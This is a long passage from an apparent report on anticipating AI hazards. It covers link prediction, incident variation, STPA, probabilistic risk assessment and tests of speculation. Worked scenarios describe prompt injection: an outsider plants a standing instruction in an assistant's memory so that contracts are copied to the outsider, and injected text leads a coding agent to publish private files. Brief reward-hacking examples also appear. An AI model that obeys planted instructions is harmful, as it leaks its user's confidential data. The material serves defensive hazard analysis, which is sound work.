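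Popularity also helps the forecasts, since the strongest methods relied on hand-picked features of the network, such as how many neighbours a concept has. The ten concepts with the most links include "neural network" and "deep learning", but also "real world", "experimental result" and "large scale". A new link to one of these may mean very little. Safety researchers are also looking for neglected combinations, which such features would tend to rank lower.

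Later work tries to make the forecasts more informative. Gu and Krenn (2024), in *Forecasting high-impact research topics via machine learning on evolving knowledge graphs*, forecast how much impact a link will have instead of whether it will appear. *FOS* (2025) provides a benchmark for links between whole fields. Shin and Whang (2026), in *Bridging Concepts*, use several language-model agents and papers from three computer-science conferences to forecast which unconnected pairs will have high impact. They report better results than various earlier methods.

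Like the 2020 map, these forecasts rely on concepts being mentioned together, a weakness that *SCoR* (2026) addresses. Its benchmark, drawn from 187,848 computer-science papers, has separate tasks for forecasting whether two concepts will appear together, whether a paper will establish a scientific relation between them, and what kind of relation it will be. For safety, a forecast that a technique will cause a certain failure would be far more useful than a forecast that some paper will mention both.

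Language models can also write forecasts as full research ideas. In *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) gave models a field's literature up to a certain date, asked for up to five ideas, and compared the ideas with later papers. They did this 624 times across 52 topics. Qwen2.5, an older open model, scored higher than GPT-4.1, but it also produced broader forecasts, which are easier to match. Li and colleagues couldn't determine how much of the advantage came from breadth, and they caution against treating a match as a precise prediction.

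We couldn't identify hazardous combinations from a forecast of research alone, even a perfect one. Researchers choose topics because they are fashionable, feasible or well funded, and a new paper linking a technique to a safety issue may describe a solution. A dangerous combination may get no papers, because companies build it without publishing or because nobody has noticed the danger. The forecasts may be more useful for predicting what engineers will build. If a program predicts that a technique will soon enter a new system type, but predicts no papers linking either to a relevant safety issue, a safety researcher might examine that combination first.

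### Varying past incidents

Another way to generate candidates is to start from something that has already gone wrong. *Transdisciplinary AI Observatory* (Aliman, Kester and Yampolskiy, 2021) proposes collecting AI incidents and working out how each could plausibly have ended worse. Risk analysts already use these worse versions, called downward counterfactuals, for events such as earthquakes and terrorist attacks.

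In Aliman and colleagues' procedure, analysts first sort incidents by whether someone intended harm and whether the risk arose before or after deployment. They then group similar incidents so that the details of a single event don't dominate. For each incident, they try, within a time limit, to imagine a plausible version that reaches a chosen level of harm. Aliman and colleagues set this threshold at 4, a risk to life, on an illustrative scale from 1 (almost no harm) to 5 (existential risk). Analysts discard incidents for which they can't think of such a version and return the others to their groups.

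In their example, 8 of 15 groups survived. For each, they wrote a short scenario describing the attacker's or designer's goals and knowledge, and the possible consequences. One scenario starts from the problems medical AI systems had after COVID-19 appeared, because their training data came from before the pandemic. With a more aggressive disease and less time to react, these systems could have given unreliable advice when hospitals depended on them most.

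To generate new combinations, one can take a past incident, change one ingredient at a time, and ask what would have followed. Aliman and colleagues instead vary the outcome of an incident. Their collection includes a fraud in which a criminal used a cloned voice of a company's chief executive to obtain about $243,000.

| What changes | New version | What might have followed |
|---|---|---|
| Technique | The caller's software also retrieves the executive's public appointments | The voice mentions real meetings and is harder to doubt |
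| Affordance | An AI assistant that can approve payments takes the call | The money leaves before any person hears the request |
| Setting | The call goes to a hospital pharmacy, in a doctor's voice | A patient receives the wrong dose |

Each version keeps most of a real event, so it needs fewer unsupported assumptions than a triple taken from a list. We know that criminals clone voices and that the deception can work. The main uncertainty is the effect of the change.

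The results depend heavily on who imagines the scenarios. Aliman and colleagues discarded the group that contained the cloned voice because they found no plausible version that threatened life, though the pharmacy call might. They also discarded a group on biased AI that included inaccurate medical diagnoses, though other analysts might easily have imagined one causing a death. Requiring lethal harm also excludes large financial losses, however likely they are.

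The incident collection also limits what the method can find. Victims may not report an incident or may not notice that AI was involved, and changing only one aspect of an incident can't produce a scenario far from what has already happened. Aliman and colleagues don't present the method as a way to predict the future. They cite Karl Popper's argument that a society can't predict its own future knowledge, and they expect some threats to arise from errors or malicious ideas that nobody has had yet.

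### What the lists leave out

These methods produce many more candidates than anyone can study, and none ranks them by danger. Morphological analysis treats every consistent configuration alike, and a covering array gives every pair the same weight. Krenn and colleagues rank their pairs, but by how likely researchers are to write about them. Someone still has to work out how each candidate could cause harm.

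A category missing from the lists is harder to deal with, because the results don't show that it is missing and someone has to think of adding it. The 2020 list of techniques has no category for tool use. The closest triples combine natural language processing with an agent, but they don't indicate that the agent can operate other software. Adding tool use as a fifteenth technique would create 220 new triples.

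Some methods include a placeholder for cases their categories don't cover. Ritchey has groups add a value such as "none of the above" when nothing in a dimension fits, and Aliman and colleagues allow a placeholder for new kinds of incident, though they never needed it. Recording that something doesn't fit can be useful, but it doesn't help people decide what to look for.

Link prediction has the same difficulty when its concepts come from a fixed list. *Explainable Forecasting of Scientific Breakthroughs from Concept Network Dynamics* (2026) uses the curated concepts of OpenAlex, an open index of research, so it can't forecast a link to a concept that isn't on the list. For 2023, it also counted two concepts as linked only if at least seven papers mentioned both, which excludes new combinations that only a few papers have mentioned. Krenn and colleagues avoided a fixed list by extracting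 concepts from the papers themselves, and Shin and Whang test forecasts for concepts that were absent from the training data. But a program can extract a concept only after someone has named it in a paper.

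## Tracing how a combination could cause harm

Before anyone can test a combination such as a language model with memory and email, or make it safer, someone has to propose how it would cause harm, in steps that other people can check. Safety engineers developed methods for this in aviation, nuclear power and other industries, and researchers have recently begun to adapt them to AI.

### Safe parts that are unsafe together

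Suppose an office's fire system unlocks every door when it detects smoke, and its burglar alarm locks every door when a window breaks. If a fire cracks a window, the two systems give the doors conflicting commands, and people may be trapped inside. Engineers call this feature interaction, where components that each meet their specification and are safe separately become unsafe together. Testing each system separately wouldn't reveal the problem.

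*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) argues that the risks of AI agents come less from individual tools than from the way tools, data and context combine. In each round of an agent's work, the model uses the result from one tool to decide which tool to call next and what to pass to it. In one case on GitHub, a site where programmers store code, injected instructions caused an agent to read private files and then publish their contents. Reading files and publishing code are both ordinary tasks for a coding agent.

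Feature interactions are harder to predict when one component is a language model. The designers of the fire system and the burglar alarm could have compared their specifications and found the conflict. Nobody has a full specification of what a language model will do with a given input, so designers can't find conflicts this way.

Similarly, in *STPA for Software Workshop*, Google engineers Klein, Barroso and Holtaus (2026) attribute most unforeseen outages in ordinary software to complex interactions between parts of a system, even when everything works as specified. They aren't neutral, since they teach a method for finding such interactions, but they have also seen a great many outages.

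### Losses and hazards

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) is based on a model of accidents that Nancy Leveson of MIT developed in the early 2000s. The model treats safety as a matter of controlling the whole system, not just keeping its parts from breaking. *From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) describes STPA's four steps: identify losses and hazards, draw the control structure, find the unsafe control actions, and work out the scenarios that could lead to them.

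Consider an office assistant built on a language model. It reads its user's email one conversation at a time, and it can send replies and new messages. It also has persistent memory, meaning it can save notes and software will supply the relevant ones in later conversations.

A loss is damage to something that a stakeholder values. Doshi and colleagues identify losses by listing the people a system affects, asking what each of them values, and describing how it could be damaged. The assistant's user values confidentiality, so one loss is private information reaching the wrong person. Clients value reliable agreements, so another loss is a client acting on a commitment that nobody made. The list also includes the user's colleagues, because the assistant handles their messages whether or not they have agreed to it.

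The analyst also lists hazards, the states of the system that could lead to these losses. One hazard here is that the assistant's memory contains an instruction the user never gave. This state could last for weeks without harming anyone. In a December 2024 USENIX article on Google's use of STPA, Google's engineers explain why it helps to think in terms of hazards. Preventing every individual failure is very hard, but if a system stays in a hazardous state for a long time, someone has a chance to notice and correct it.

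### The control structure

The analyst next draws a diagram of who or what controls what. A controller, which may be a person, an organisation or a program, takes control actions that affect a controlled process. The controller uses feedback from the process to update its model of the process and choose its next action.

In the office, the user controls the assistant through requests and corrections, and learns what it has done from its reports and the sent mail folder. The assistant controls the outgoing mail and the memory, and gets feedback from incoming messages and saved notes.

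Unlike the list of components, the diagram shows that the assistant both saves notes to memory and later uses them when deciding what to do. Anyone who can influence what the assistant saves therefore has some control over its future emails, and anyone with the user's address can try. This path exists only when the assistant has both memory and email. Nothing tells the user when the assistant saves a note, so the diagram also lacks an arrow that should be there.

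### Four kinds of unsafe action

The analyst then takes each control action and asks how it could be unsafe in each of four ways.

| Kind of unsafe action | Sending email | Saving a note |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant fails to act when it should | It agrees a new meeting time with one client and doesn't tell the others | It doesn't save the user's instruction to stop writing to a former employee |
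| It acts when it shouldn't, or acts wrongly | It includes a colleague's medical details in a reply | It saves a stranger's request as if the user had made it |
| It acts at the wrong time or in the wrong order | It sends a price before the user has approved it | It saves a correction after it has already used the old figure |
| It stops too soon or continues too long | It keeps sending holiday replies after the user has returned | It keeps a permission that the user meant for one day |

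A full entry has five parts: the controller, the kind of unsafe action, the action itself, the context that makes it unsafe, and the hazard it leads to. The context is essential because the same action can be safe in other circumstances. For example, a colleague might have asked for her medical details to be sent to the personnel department.

### Loss scenarios

Finally, the analyst works out why an unsafe action might happen. The engineers in the USENIX article consider four possible causes: the controller may behave wrongly, its feedback may be wrong or missing, its action may never arrive, or the controlled process may misbehave. For the office assistant, examining feedback is the most productive, revealing at least three scenarios that neither memory nor email would create alone.

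An outsider emails the user with a routine-sounding request to copy all future contracts to a compliance address, which the outsider controls. The assistant saves this as a standing preference. Three weeks later, the user tells it to send a contract to a client, and it copies in the outsider. The outsider needed email to plant the instruction and receive the contract, and the instruction lasted beyond the first conversation only because the assistant had memory. The scenario implies that a note based on incoming mail must not determine the recipients or contents of a message unless the user has confirmed it. To enforce this constraint, the software has to record where each note came from. The constraint would also prevent an innocent version, in which a colleague asks for one week's figures to go to her deputy and the assistant keeps sending him the figures every week.

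In another scenario, a colleague emails the user to say that she has to postpone a deadline because she is having chemotherapy. The assistant saves the new date and the reason. When a client asks in a separate conversation why the deadline has moved, the assistant tells him about the chemotherapy. Without memory, it would have seen only the client's conversation, and without email it could have told only the user, who already knew. The constraint here is that each note must list the people who may know its contents, and software must withhold the note when the assistant writes to anyone else. This scenario assumes that the assistant reads one conversation at a time. If it could search the whole mailbox, it could find the colleague's message without memory, so email access alone would be enough to cause the harm.

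The assistant can also mistake its own guess for a confirmed fact. It tells a client that delivery will probably be on 12 March, though nobody has set a date. The client replies that 12 March is fine. The assistant saves a note that the client has confirmed the date, then tells the warehouse and the haulier that it is settled. This error requires both email, which makes the guess look confirmed, and memory, which carries it into other conversations. To prevent it, the software must trace each saved fact to its original source and must not count a reply that repeats the assistant's own statement as independent confirmation.

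People can now check each step of these accounts separately. The planted instruction causes harm only if the assistant saves it, retrieves it for the right task and follows it, and if the user doesn't notice the extra recipient. Evidence that any of these steps rarely happens would make the whole scenario less plausible, and a designer can prevent the harm at whichever step is easiest to block.

### Turning constraints into rules

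Doshi and colleagues applied similar steps to a simpler agent that resolves clashes in a user's calendar. Its three tools list events, change an event and send email. In their example, the user schedules treatment for a sexually transmitted disease at the same time as a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting and reveals the appointment in its message to colleagues, even though no attacker is involved and every tool works correctly.

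Doshi and colleagues derived two requirements from the losses. Notifications must contain only essential details unless the user authorises more, and the agent must promptly inform everyone attending an event when it changes. A language model may follow such requirements most of the time, but nobody can verify that it always will. They therefore rewrote the requirements as rules that separate software could check. The information-flow rule is that no email may contain data private to someone other than its recipient, and anything derived from private data is at least as private. The other rule is that each change to an event must be followed directly by one email to every attendee.

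The checking software would forbid some sequences of actions, require others, allow safe ones, and ask the user to confirm the rest. Asking every time would be simpler, but people who see too many confirmation requests stop reading them.

Doshi and colleagues tested the design in Alloy, a language for describing systems in formal logic. Its analyser examines every possible sequence of events up to a chosen length. Without the rules, the analyser quickly found sequences that leaked private data into an external email. With the rules, it found none, and the agent could still create an event, move it and notify the participants.

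This is a strong result about a model of the system, but it assumes that the data is labelled correctly. Doshi and colleagues want the tools themselves to supply the labels, such as whether an event title is private. That is fairly easy for a calendar but would be harder for the office assistant, whose notes may summarise ten emails with different restrictions. If the language model chose the label for such a note, the guarantee would again depend on that model's judgement. Doshi and colleagues also limit their approach to agents with a narrow task, because precise requirements are difficult to write for a general agent. They had not yet built the software to intercept a real agent's actions.

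### The same analysis with three techniques

Rismani and colleagues studied how well STPA works for different kinds of AI by applying it to three systems. They used what they learned to write a guideline called PHASE (Process-oriented Hazard Analysis for AI Systems).

| System | Technique | Who decides | Losses considered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early warning of sepsis in preterm infants | Linear regression | A clinician, after an alert | Life or injury, time, the physician's credibility, patient privacy |
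| Insulin delivery for people with diabetes | Reinforcement learning | The system | Life or injury, quality of life, efficiency, money |
| Images for video storyboards | Text-to-image generation | An artist using the system as a tool | Creativity, diversity, accessibility, efficiency, quality, reputation |

The four steps worked for all three, but the technique affected which parts of the system were useful to examine. In the insulin system, a program clearly takes over from people in adjusting the dose, so the analysts could reason directly about unsafe doses. With the image generator, even developers had little insight into or control over what the model had learned, so the analysts learned more by examining the choices people make before and after the model runs, such as how strictly to filter harmful images or whether to publish a picture.

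The sepsis system's type can change without any change to its technique. It is meant to advise physicians, but if a hospital requires them to follow its alerts, the program effectively controls the treatment, and a false alarm that a physician might have dismissed now leads to tests or drugs. Rismani and colleagues therefore recommend drawing control relationships according to how people use a system in practice. An analyst who looked only at the code would find the same linear model in both cases.

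They also found scenarios that analysts of conventional systems don't usually consider, in which a system's abilities change faster than its safeguards. Retraining, an update or a new group of users can invalidate assumptions that were correct when the analysts made them. In one of the more familiar scenarios, the team that builds a model can't get information from the team that collected its data years earlier.

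The lead author carried out the analyses. For the sepsis case she relied mainly on a published article and a preliminary meeting, whereas for the insulin case she met two researchers monthly for eight months. She then checked the hazards against existing literature and with experts. This is a reasonable way to catch mistakes, but it can't show that the method finds new hazards, since any hazard in the literature is already known.

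### When a language model controls a robot

In a robot, the analyst has to follow a fault through software and into the physical world. *From bits to atoms*, a September 2026 survey by Feng, Zhang and colleagues, divides robotic systems into four layers. The bottom layer contains the sensors and motors. The second contains the operating systems and communication software that connect this hardware to the third layer, the programs that perceive, plan and decide. These programs now often include language models. The top layer contains cloud services, training data and updates.

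Feng and colleagues mainly argue that failures rarely stay in the layer where they start. For example, a false signal can hide an obstacle from a laser sensor. The planner then chooses a path through the obstacle, and the motors correctly carry out the plan. The result is the same whether the signal comes from an attacker's laser or an unlucky reflection. They also observe that a perception model that is harmless in ordinary software can be hazardous once it is connected to motors.

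Safeguards for chatbots don't cover this path well, because they look for harmful language. Suppose someone tells a kitchen robot to bring the soup quickly. The request contains nothing objectionable, so the language model passes it on. The planner finds a short route, and the motors stay within their limits. The robot then turns sharply beside a child and spills boiling soup. The danger came from the combination of speed, hot liquid and a nearby person. Feng and colleagues propose checking planned actions against physical constraints as well as checking their meaning, and providing hardware safeguards that can block an unsafe command during execution.

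Feng and colleagues associate STPA mainly with the two lower layers, where engineers have used it for hardware and conventional control software. PHASE and the calendar agent suggest that analysts can also apply it to higher layers. The layers also help analysts find interactions that a diagram of a single layer would miss, although Feng and colleagues acknowledge that other divisions suit other purposes.

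### Estimating how likely a pathway is

STPA produces scenarios and constraints, whereas probabilistic risk assessment estimates which scenarios are most likely and which would do the most damage. In 1975, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published a study that divided reactor accidents into smaller events, assigned each a probability and combined the probabilities. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes the study as the first large-scale use of such methods to estimate the probability of a catastrophic failure in a complex engineered system.

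*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) explains why tracing how harm could occur is harder for AI than for a power grid. Engineers can assess a grid by combining the failure rates of its generators, lines and breakers. A neural network doesn't divide into parts with known failure rates, and it may fail in a way nobody has anticipated.

Their framework therefore starts from aspects of the AI system under four headings. For the office assistant, these might include:

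- a capability, such as writing convincingly in the user's style;
- domain knowledge, such as how the company approves payments;
- an affordance, such as sending email;
- an impact domain, such as privacy or finance.

Assessors consider how a system could cause harm by doing something well or by doing it badly. For example, an assistant that writes convincingly can help a fraudster, and an assistant that misunderstands payment rules can cause a loss even if no fraudster is involved.

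Assessors then trace pathways in both directions. Working forwards can reveal harms that nobody had thought of. Starting from the ability to save notes, an assessor might ask who can influence a note, what the assistant will do with it later, and who will be affected. Working backwards is useful because it starts from a harm that matters. If a contract leaked, the assessor would ask who sent it, why the outsider was a recipient, and where the instruction to include them came from.

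For a harm that requires three steps, the probability is

P(harm) = P(A) × P(B, given A) × P(C, given A and B)

Wisakanto and colleagues use broad bands, such as orders of magnitude, because nobody has the data for exact values. As an invented example, suppose the chance that the assistant saves a planted instruction is between 1% and 10%. The chance that it later follows a saved instruction and the chance that nobody then stops the message are each between 10% and 100%. Multiplying the lower values gives 0.01%, and multiplying the upper values gives 10%. For a company that receives 1,000 such emails a year, this could mean anywhere from one leak in ten years to 100 leaks a year.

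An estimate that covers a factor of 1,000 is too wide to settle whether the product is safe, but an exact value for any one step would narrow the range to a factor of 100. It also matters how likely each step is once the earlier ones have happened, because an attacker who words an email so that the assistant will save it can probably also word it so that the assistant will obey. Bayesian networks, diagrams of how the probability of each event depends on others, can represent such links. Jackson and colleagues count this as an advantage over some simpler models, which treat the steps as independent or only weakly related. But they also note that large networks are hard to compute and that well-calibrated probabilities are hard to get from experts.

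### Does structured analysis find more?

The best-known evidence from a software company comes from Google, where a program monitored how much computing capacity each internal service used and automatically reduced the quotas of services that seemed to need less. In 2021, the program received a usage figure for one critical service that was far too low and, as designed, calculated a new quota from it. The system held the reduction for several weeks so that someone could intervene, but nobody received a warning. The reduction then took effect and caused a major outage.

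According to the USENIX article, engineers had paid a lot of attention to the program's calculations but less to the information it received. STPA requires analysts to examine both. Google has since applied STPA to some of its most complex systems and found hundreds of scenarios. Each analysis took a few engineer-weeks. *Mapping a Better Future with STPA* (Klein, 2025) also reports that STPA exposed critical design flaws that traditional methods had missed.

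Part of the benefit may come just from drawing a better diagram. Holthaus's *Teaching a new way to prevent outages at Google* compares a 33-box data-flow diagram, with arrows running in all directions, to a four-box control structure. As soon as the analysts had drawn the control structure, they noticed that one controller wasn't getting the information it needed for its decisions.

Holthaus also describes difficulties in teaching the method. Google began its training in 2021 with a class of 40. When it later offered a three-day workshop, only about half of those registered came, and most participants didn't go on to analyse their own systems. People need considerable practice, and usually an expert's help, before they get much from the method.

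All this makes it plausible that STPA finds more than unstructured discussion, but neither Holthaus nor the USENIX article describes a controlled comparison. In such a comparison, similar teams would examine the same system for the same number of hours, some using STPA and some brainstorming, and independent judges would decide which scenarios were real. We can't tell from a count of hundreds of scenarios how many would ever have caused an outage, or how many an experienced team would have found without STPA.

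Language models could reduce the labour. Qi, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models*, had ChatGPT analyse an emergency braking system and an electricity management system that human experts had already studied. ChatGPT was too unreliable on its own, but repeated exchanges between it and experts sometimes seemed to produce better results than the experts had achieved alone. The comparison stopped at unsafe control actions, so it provides no evidence about loss scenarios. Today's models are also much stronger than the ones tested.

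In *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) use software to create an entry for each combination of controller, action and one of the four kinds of unsafe action, so the analysis doesn't rely on a model to recall every case. For each entry, the model must either describe a danger or explain why the entry doesn't apply. It can still dismiss a real danger with a bad explanation.

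Tetteh and colleagues used the tool to analyse itself, since it may cite safety standards that don't exist or propose constraints too vague to test. They drew up 29 principles for such tools from that analysis, then tested whether models could recover them from the tool's design. A pair of models that included Claude Opus 4.8 recovered 26, and a weaker pair recovered 15. Better models evidently help, but the test measures only the recovery of known answers, and the scoring software only looked for certain patterns of words. They also disclose that coverage jumped to 100% in an earlier test, but that the jump disappeared when they repeated the test under fixed settings.

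### Failures that nobody listed

Classical risk assessment assumes that experts can identify most failure modes in advance, which is reasonable for a pump or a valve. Jackson and colleagues argue that the assumption fits AI systems poorly because language models work in open-ended settings, their reasoning is opaque, and errors in their output can be hard to notice.

STPA depends less on a list of broken parts, but it still depends on the diagram. If the analysts of the office assistant had left out the people who send email, they would have missed the planted instruction, and their tables would have looked just as complete. Qi and colleagues note that experts' opinions can make the results inconsistent or biased. An update can also make an accurate diagram out of date, for example by giving the assistant access to the company's payment system.

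Jackson and colleagues held a workshop with 22 experts in AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modelling and governance, focusing on catastrophic misuse and some forms of loss of control. They conclude that the field has no consensus on the state of the art, even though the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "state of the art" methods. They call the framework of Wisakanto (a co-author of theirs) and colleagues robust and defensible, but list validation among the open questions, including how to measure a risk model's quality and keep track of its assumptions.

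Waiting to see whether accidents happen is a slow way to validate such models. Suppose one risk model predicts a serious accident every 10 years on average, and another predicts one every 100 years. Under a Poisson distribution, the chance of five years without an accident is about 61% for the first model and 95% for the second. Five years without an accident would favour the second model by odds of only about 1.6 to 1, and by then the developer would probably have replaced the AI system they both described.

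## Judging whether a conjectured problem is too speculative

Writing out a danger in steps makes it easier to check, but it can also make a weak idea look well supported. An analyst could fill in the same kind of table for an office assistant that leaks a contract and for an AI system that seizes the world's power stations. Researchers and philosophers have proposed several tests for telling a reasonable conjecture from an idle one, often while debating technologies much further in the future than an office assistant. These tests sometimes give different results for the same case.

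### Restating the worry as an experiment

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues asked for more anticipation without too much speculation, citing *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016). Much of the public discussion of AI accidents at that time concerned superintelligent agents (systems far more capable than any person) with the wrong objective. Amodei and colleagues thought that people could discuss accidents productively without such scenarios, which tended to produce imprecise speculation. They preferred to describe accidents as practical, though often quite general, problems with current machine learning, and chose five that were "ready for experimentation today".

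"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" uses a fictional office-cleaning robot as its running example. If its designers reward the robot only for moving a box across the room, it will probably knock over a vase in the way. The reward covers only one aspect of the room, so the robot has no incentive to avoid damaging anything else. A superintelligent agent that wrecks a city on the way to its goal would have the same fault, but researchers can study robots like this one now.

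Restating the worry like this also makes proposed solutions precise enough to test. Designers might penalise the robot for any difference between the room's current state and its starting state. Amodei and colleagues point out that the robot would then resist changes made by anyone else. Designers could instead compare the room with how it would have looked if the robot had done nothing, but doing nothing can also cause harm, for example when the robot is carrying a heavy box and can't safely stop. A researcher could fill a simulated room with fragile objects and count the breakages under each rule.

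The conjecture about the office assistant with memory and email passes this test easily. "Its memory could be turned against its owner" is vague, but a researcher can check it by sending a test assistant 100 emails that contain planted requests and counting how many of the requests the assistant saves as its owner's wishes and later obeys.

The test can also reject a real problem if today's systems are too weak to show it. Amodei and colleagues note that an agent may need to be quite sophisticated before it can exploit its reward dangerously, which may explain why so few people had studied the problem. They could still include it because it has a small version, such as a robot that switches off its camera so that it sees no mess. Some conjectured problems have no such version. For example, if a harm arose only when a million assistants from one supplier answered each other's messages, a trial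 with ten of them might look safe.

A problem isn't necessarily important just because it is easy to study. For example, researchers could easily study images altered to fool a neural network, but few real attackers had any reason to use them.

### Assuming that current methods continue

A developer who waits for proof of a severe danger may get it too late. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes how the AI company Google DeepMind proposes to choose which risks to work on without waiting for proof. The paper considers artificial general intelligence (AGI) that would match the top 1% of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. Under its approach, researchers work on a risk if they can foresee how AI systems would acquire the capabilities that the risk requires, and defer it if they can't.

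Their forecasts assume that developers will keep improving AI as they do now, by using more computation and data, finding more efficient algorithms, and relying on learning and search. They count tool use and scaffolding as part of this approach. Their evidence for the assumption extends to 2030. They argue that computation, data and algorithmic efficiency can all plausibly keep increasing until then, and that no mature alternative shows similar progress or has comparable investment and expertise behind it.

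Shah and colleagues also consider what would happen if they were wrong. If progress slowed drastically, much of their research would lose its relevance, but so would the dangers it addresses. If a different approach replaced the current one, many of their plans would no longer be suitable and they would have to start again.

Most of the combinations in the earlier sections fit well within this assumption because they add memory, tools or motors to existing models. The assumption excludes goal drift, in which a model reasons so powerfully while in use that it revises its basic concepts, and its goals change as a result. Shah and colleagues deferred this risk because current reasoning seemed far too weak to cause it. They cited design limits on how many sequential steps a model can reason through, and ARC-AGI, a benchmark of puzzles meant to be easy for people and hard for AI.

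Scores on the original version of the benchmark have risen greatly since its introduction, so it is now a much weaker reason for waiting. A high score on puzzles doesn't show that any model's goals drift. But Shah and colleagues recommended monitoring the ability the benchmark tests, learning new skills while in use, so by their own rule someone should now reconsider the deferral.

Deferring work on a risk is sensible only if a warning will come in time. Shah and colleagues expect a warning because capabilities have not usually jumped when computation and research effort grew gradually. But they accept that progress may accelerate, so a warning might come only months ahead rather than years.

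They also mention that dangerous capabilities might arise from several components working together, each of which is easy to reproduce. This possibility matters a great deal for new combinations. Safeguards inside one component would then achieve little, because an attacker could rebuild that component without them. Their approach to misuse assumes instead that dangerous capabilities will appear in advanced models from a few central developers. Someone who used the whole approach to filter conjectured problems could therefore dismiss one that is possible with current methods.

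They exclude some other harms for reasons unrelated to speculation. They leave out harms that emerge from the interaction of many people, organisations and AI systems, because these often need new norms or institutions. They also leave out an AI system's honest mistakes, because ordinary safety engineering should make severe harm from them much less likely. This last exclusion would cover the assistant that mistakes its own guess for a confirmed delivery date, even though that problem is plausible.

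### When "if" turns into "then"

Philosophers had a similar dispute about nanotechnology, which some writers expected to bring immortality and machines that read minds. In *If and Then*, Nordmann (2007) objected to a pattern in these writers' arguments, in which a sentence opens with a development that might conceivably happen and ends with a consequence that needs attention now. The reader stops asking whether the development will happen, and "an imagined future overwhelms the present".

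Nordmann gives the example of a legitimate claim that if we could ever conquer ageing, we would have to ask whether withholding the treatment amounted to murder. This gets shortened to the claim that anyone who doubts the research today is complicit in murder. His AI example is the claim that if machines come to act more and more independently, we need to change criminal law to hold them responsible. He argues that ethical concern is a scarce resource, and that directing it at incredible futures leaves less for developments already under way.

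Nordmann has no objection to some "if" statements, such as the claim that if global warming continues, the Netherlands will be under water within decades. He observes that this claim led people to ask whether the trend would continue and whether they could stop it. Both questions concern conditions that people can investigate today.

This contrast gives a usable test. For example, someone might write that purchasing assistants will push up prices if they negotiate with each other, so governments must rewrite competition law. Before discussing the law, a careful reader would ask whether companies let assistants agree on prices at all, how much of the others' offers each assistant can see, and whether prices have risen anywhere as a result. The conjecture may survive these questions, but a writer who goes straight to the new law has skipped them.

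Roache replied to this kind of criticism in *Ethics, speculation, and values* (2008). She argues that refusing to discuss scenarios that seem too speculative would leave scientific progress without ethical guidance and rule out some of the most important projects in ethics. Nordmann himself praises the ethics of reproductive medicine for following very closely behind new techniques. That may be close enough when clinics adopt a technique one by one, but a software company can release a new feature to every customer on the same day.

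Both of them can be right if we separate two uses of speculation. People can explore a scenario to find out what it would involve and what evidence would count for or against it, without claiming that it will happen. If they use the scenario to ask for money or a law, they need some evidence that its assumptions hold. A list of untried combinations is exploration, and it does no harm as long as nobody presents it as a forecast.

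### Possible in what sense?

Nordmann also complains that writers confuse what the laws of nature allow (physical possibility) with what people can build (technical possibility). An assistant that predicted every client's reply by simulating the client's brain might be physically possible, but nobody knows how to build one. An assistant with memory and email is technically possible, because both components exist and connecting them is ordinary programming.

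Showing that a possibility is consistent with what we know takes more than noting that nobody has refuted it. For the planted instruction, an analyst can show consistency by checking that the software can save text from an email and supply it weeks later, and that the model can add a recipient to a message. Suppose someone claims instead that memory might make an assistant secretly loyal to whoever writes to it most often. Nobody has refuted this claim, but only because nobody has said how memory would have that effect.

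We shouldn't act on such a claim just because the imagined harm is enormous and we can't rule it out, since the opposite is often just as possible. Memory might also make the assistant more loyal to its user, and nobody has refuted that either. If neither claim comes with a mechanism, neither is a reason to build the assistant differently.

Expected value, the value of an outcome multiplied by its probability, doesn't settle whether a conjectured problem is too speculative. Grba (2025) points out in *Insidious Imaginaries* that it is difficult to apply rigorously when information about the probabilities is poor. If a harm would kill 10 billion people, a guessed probability of one in a million gives 10,000 expected deaths, and a guess of one in a billion gives 10. The result depends on the guess, and nothing in the argument supports one guess over the other.

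A mere possibility of harm deserves more weight when there is a reason to expect the harm over an equally conceivable benefit. For example, an outsider who can profit from planting an instruction for an assistant will keep trying until one works, whereas no similar pressure makes the assistant safer by accident. The possibility also deserves more weight if the harm would be irreversible or widespread, or if the system is so new that a clean record is little evidence of safety. Even then, the first step is usually to look for a mechanism, which takes very little effort.

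### Multiplying the steps

A long chain of plausible steps is less likely than it feels. If a harm requires five independent steps and each has a probability of 0.7, the probability of the whole chain is

0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.17

A reader who found every step likely would still have to conclude that the harm probably won't happen by this route. But there may be other routes. If there are three, all independent and all equally likely, the harm fails to happen only if all three fail:

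1 − (1 − 0.17)<sup>3</sup> ≈ 0.42

The result depends heavily on how the steps and routes are related, as these invented cases show.

| Assumptions | Probability of harm |
|---|---|
| One route, five steps at 0.7 | 0.17 |
| One route, five steps at 0.5 | 0.03 |
| One route, five steps at 0.9 | 0.59 |
| One route, ten steps at 0.7 | 0.03 |
| One route, five steps that all depend on the attacker's skill | 0.31 |
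| Three separate routes, each with five steps at 0.7 | 0.42 |
| Three routes that differ only in the last step | 0.23 |

In the skilled-attacker case, half of all attackers are skilled and succeed at each step with probability 0.9, while the others succeed with probability 0.5. The average for each step is still 0.7. But an attacker who gets through the first step is more likely to be skilled, and so is more likely to get through the second. Multiplying the averages would therefore give little more than half the true probability of getting through every step.

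A problem is less likely when the routes to it share steps than when they are separate. If all three routes need the assistant to save a planted note, and also share the next three steps, blocking any of those four steps stops all three routes. Counting the routes as separate would then nearly double the estimate of how likely the problem is.

The number of steps depends partly on how someone describes the scenario. A sceptic can split each of the five steps in two, give every half a probability of 0.7, and arrive at an overall probability of about 0.03. But if each whole step still has a probability of 0.7, the probability of each half should be about 0.84. A believer can make the opposite mistake by merging several doubtful steps into one that sounds reasonable.

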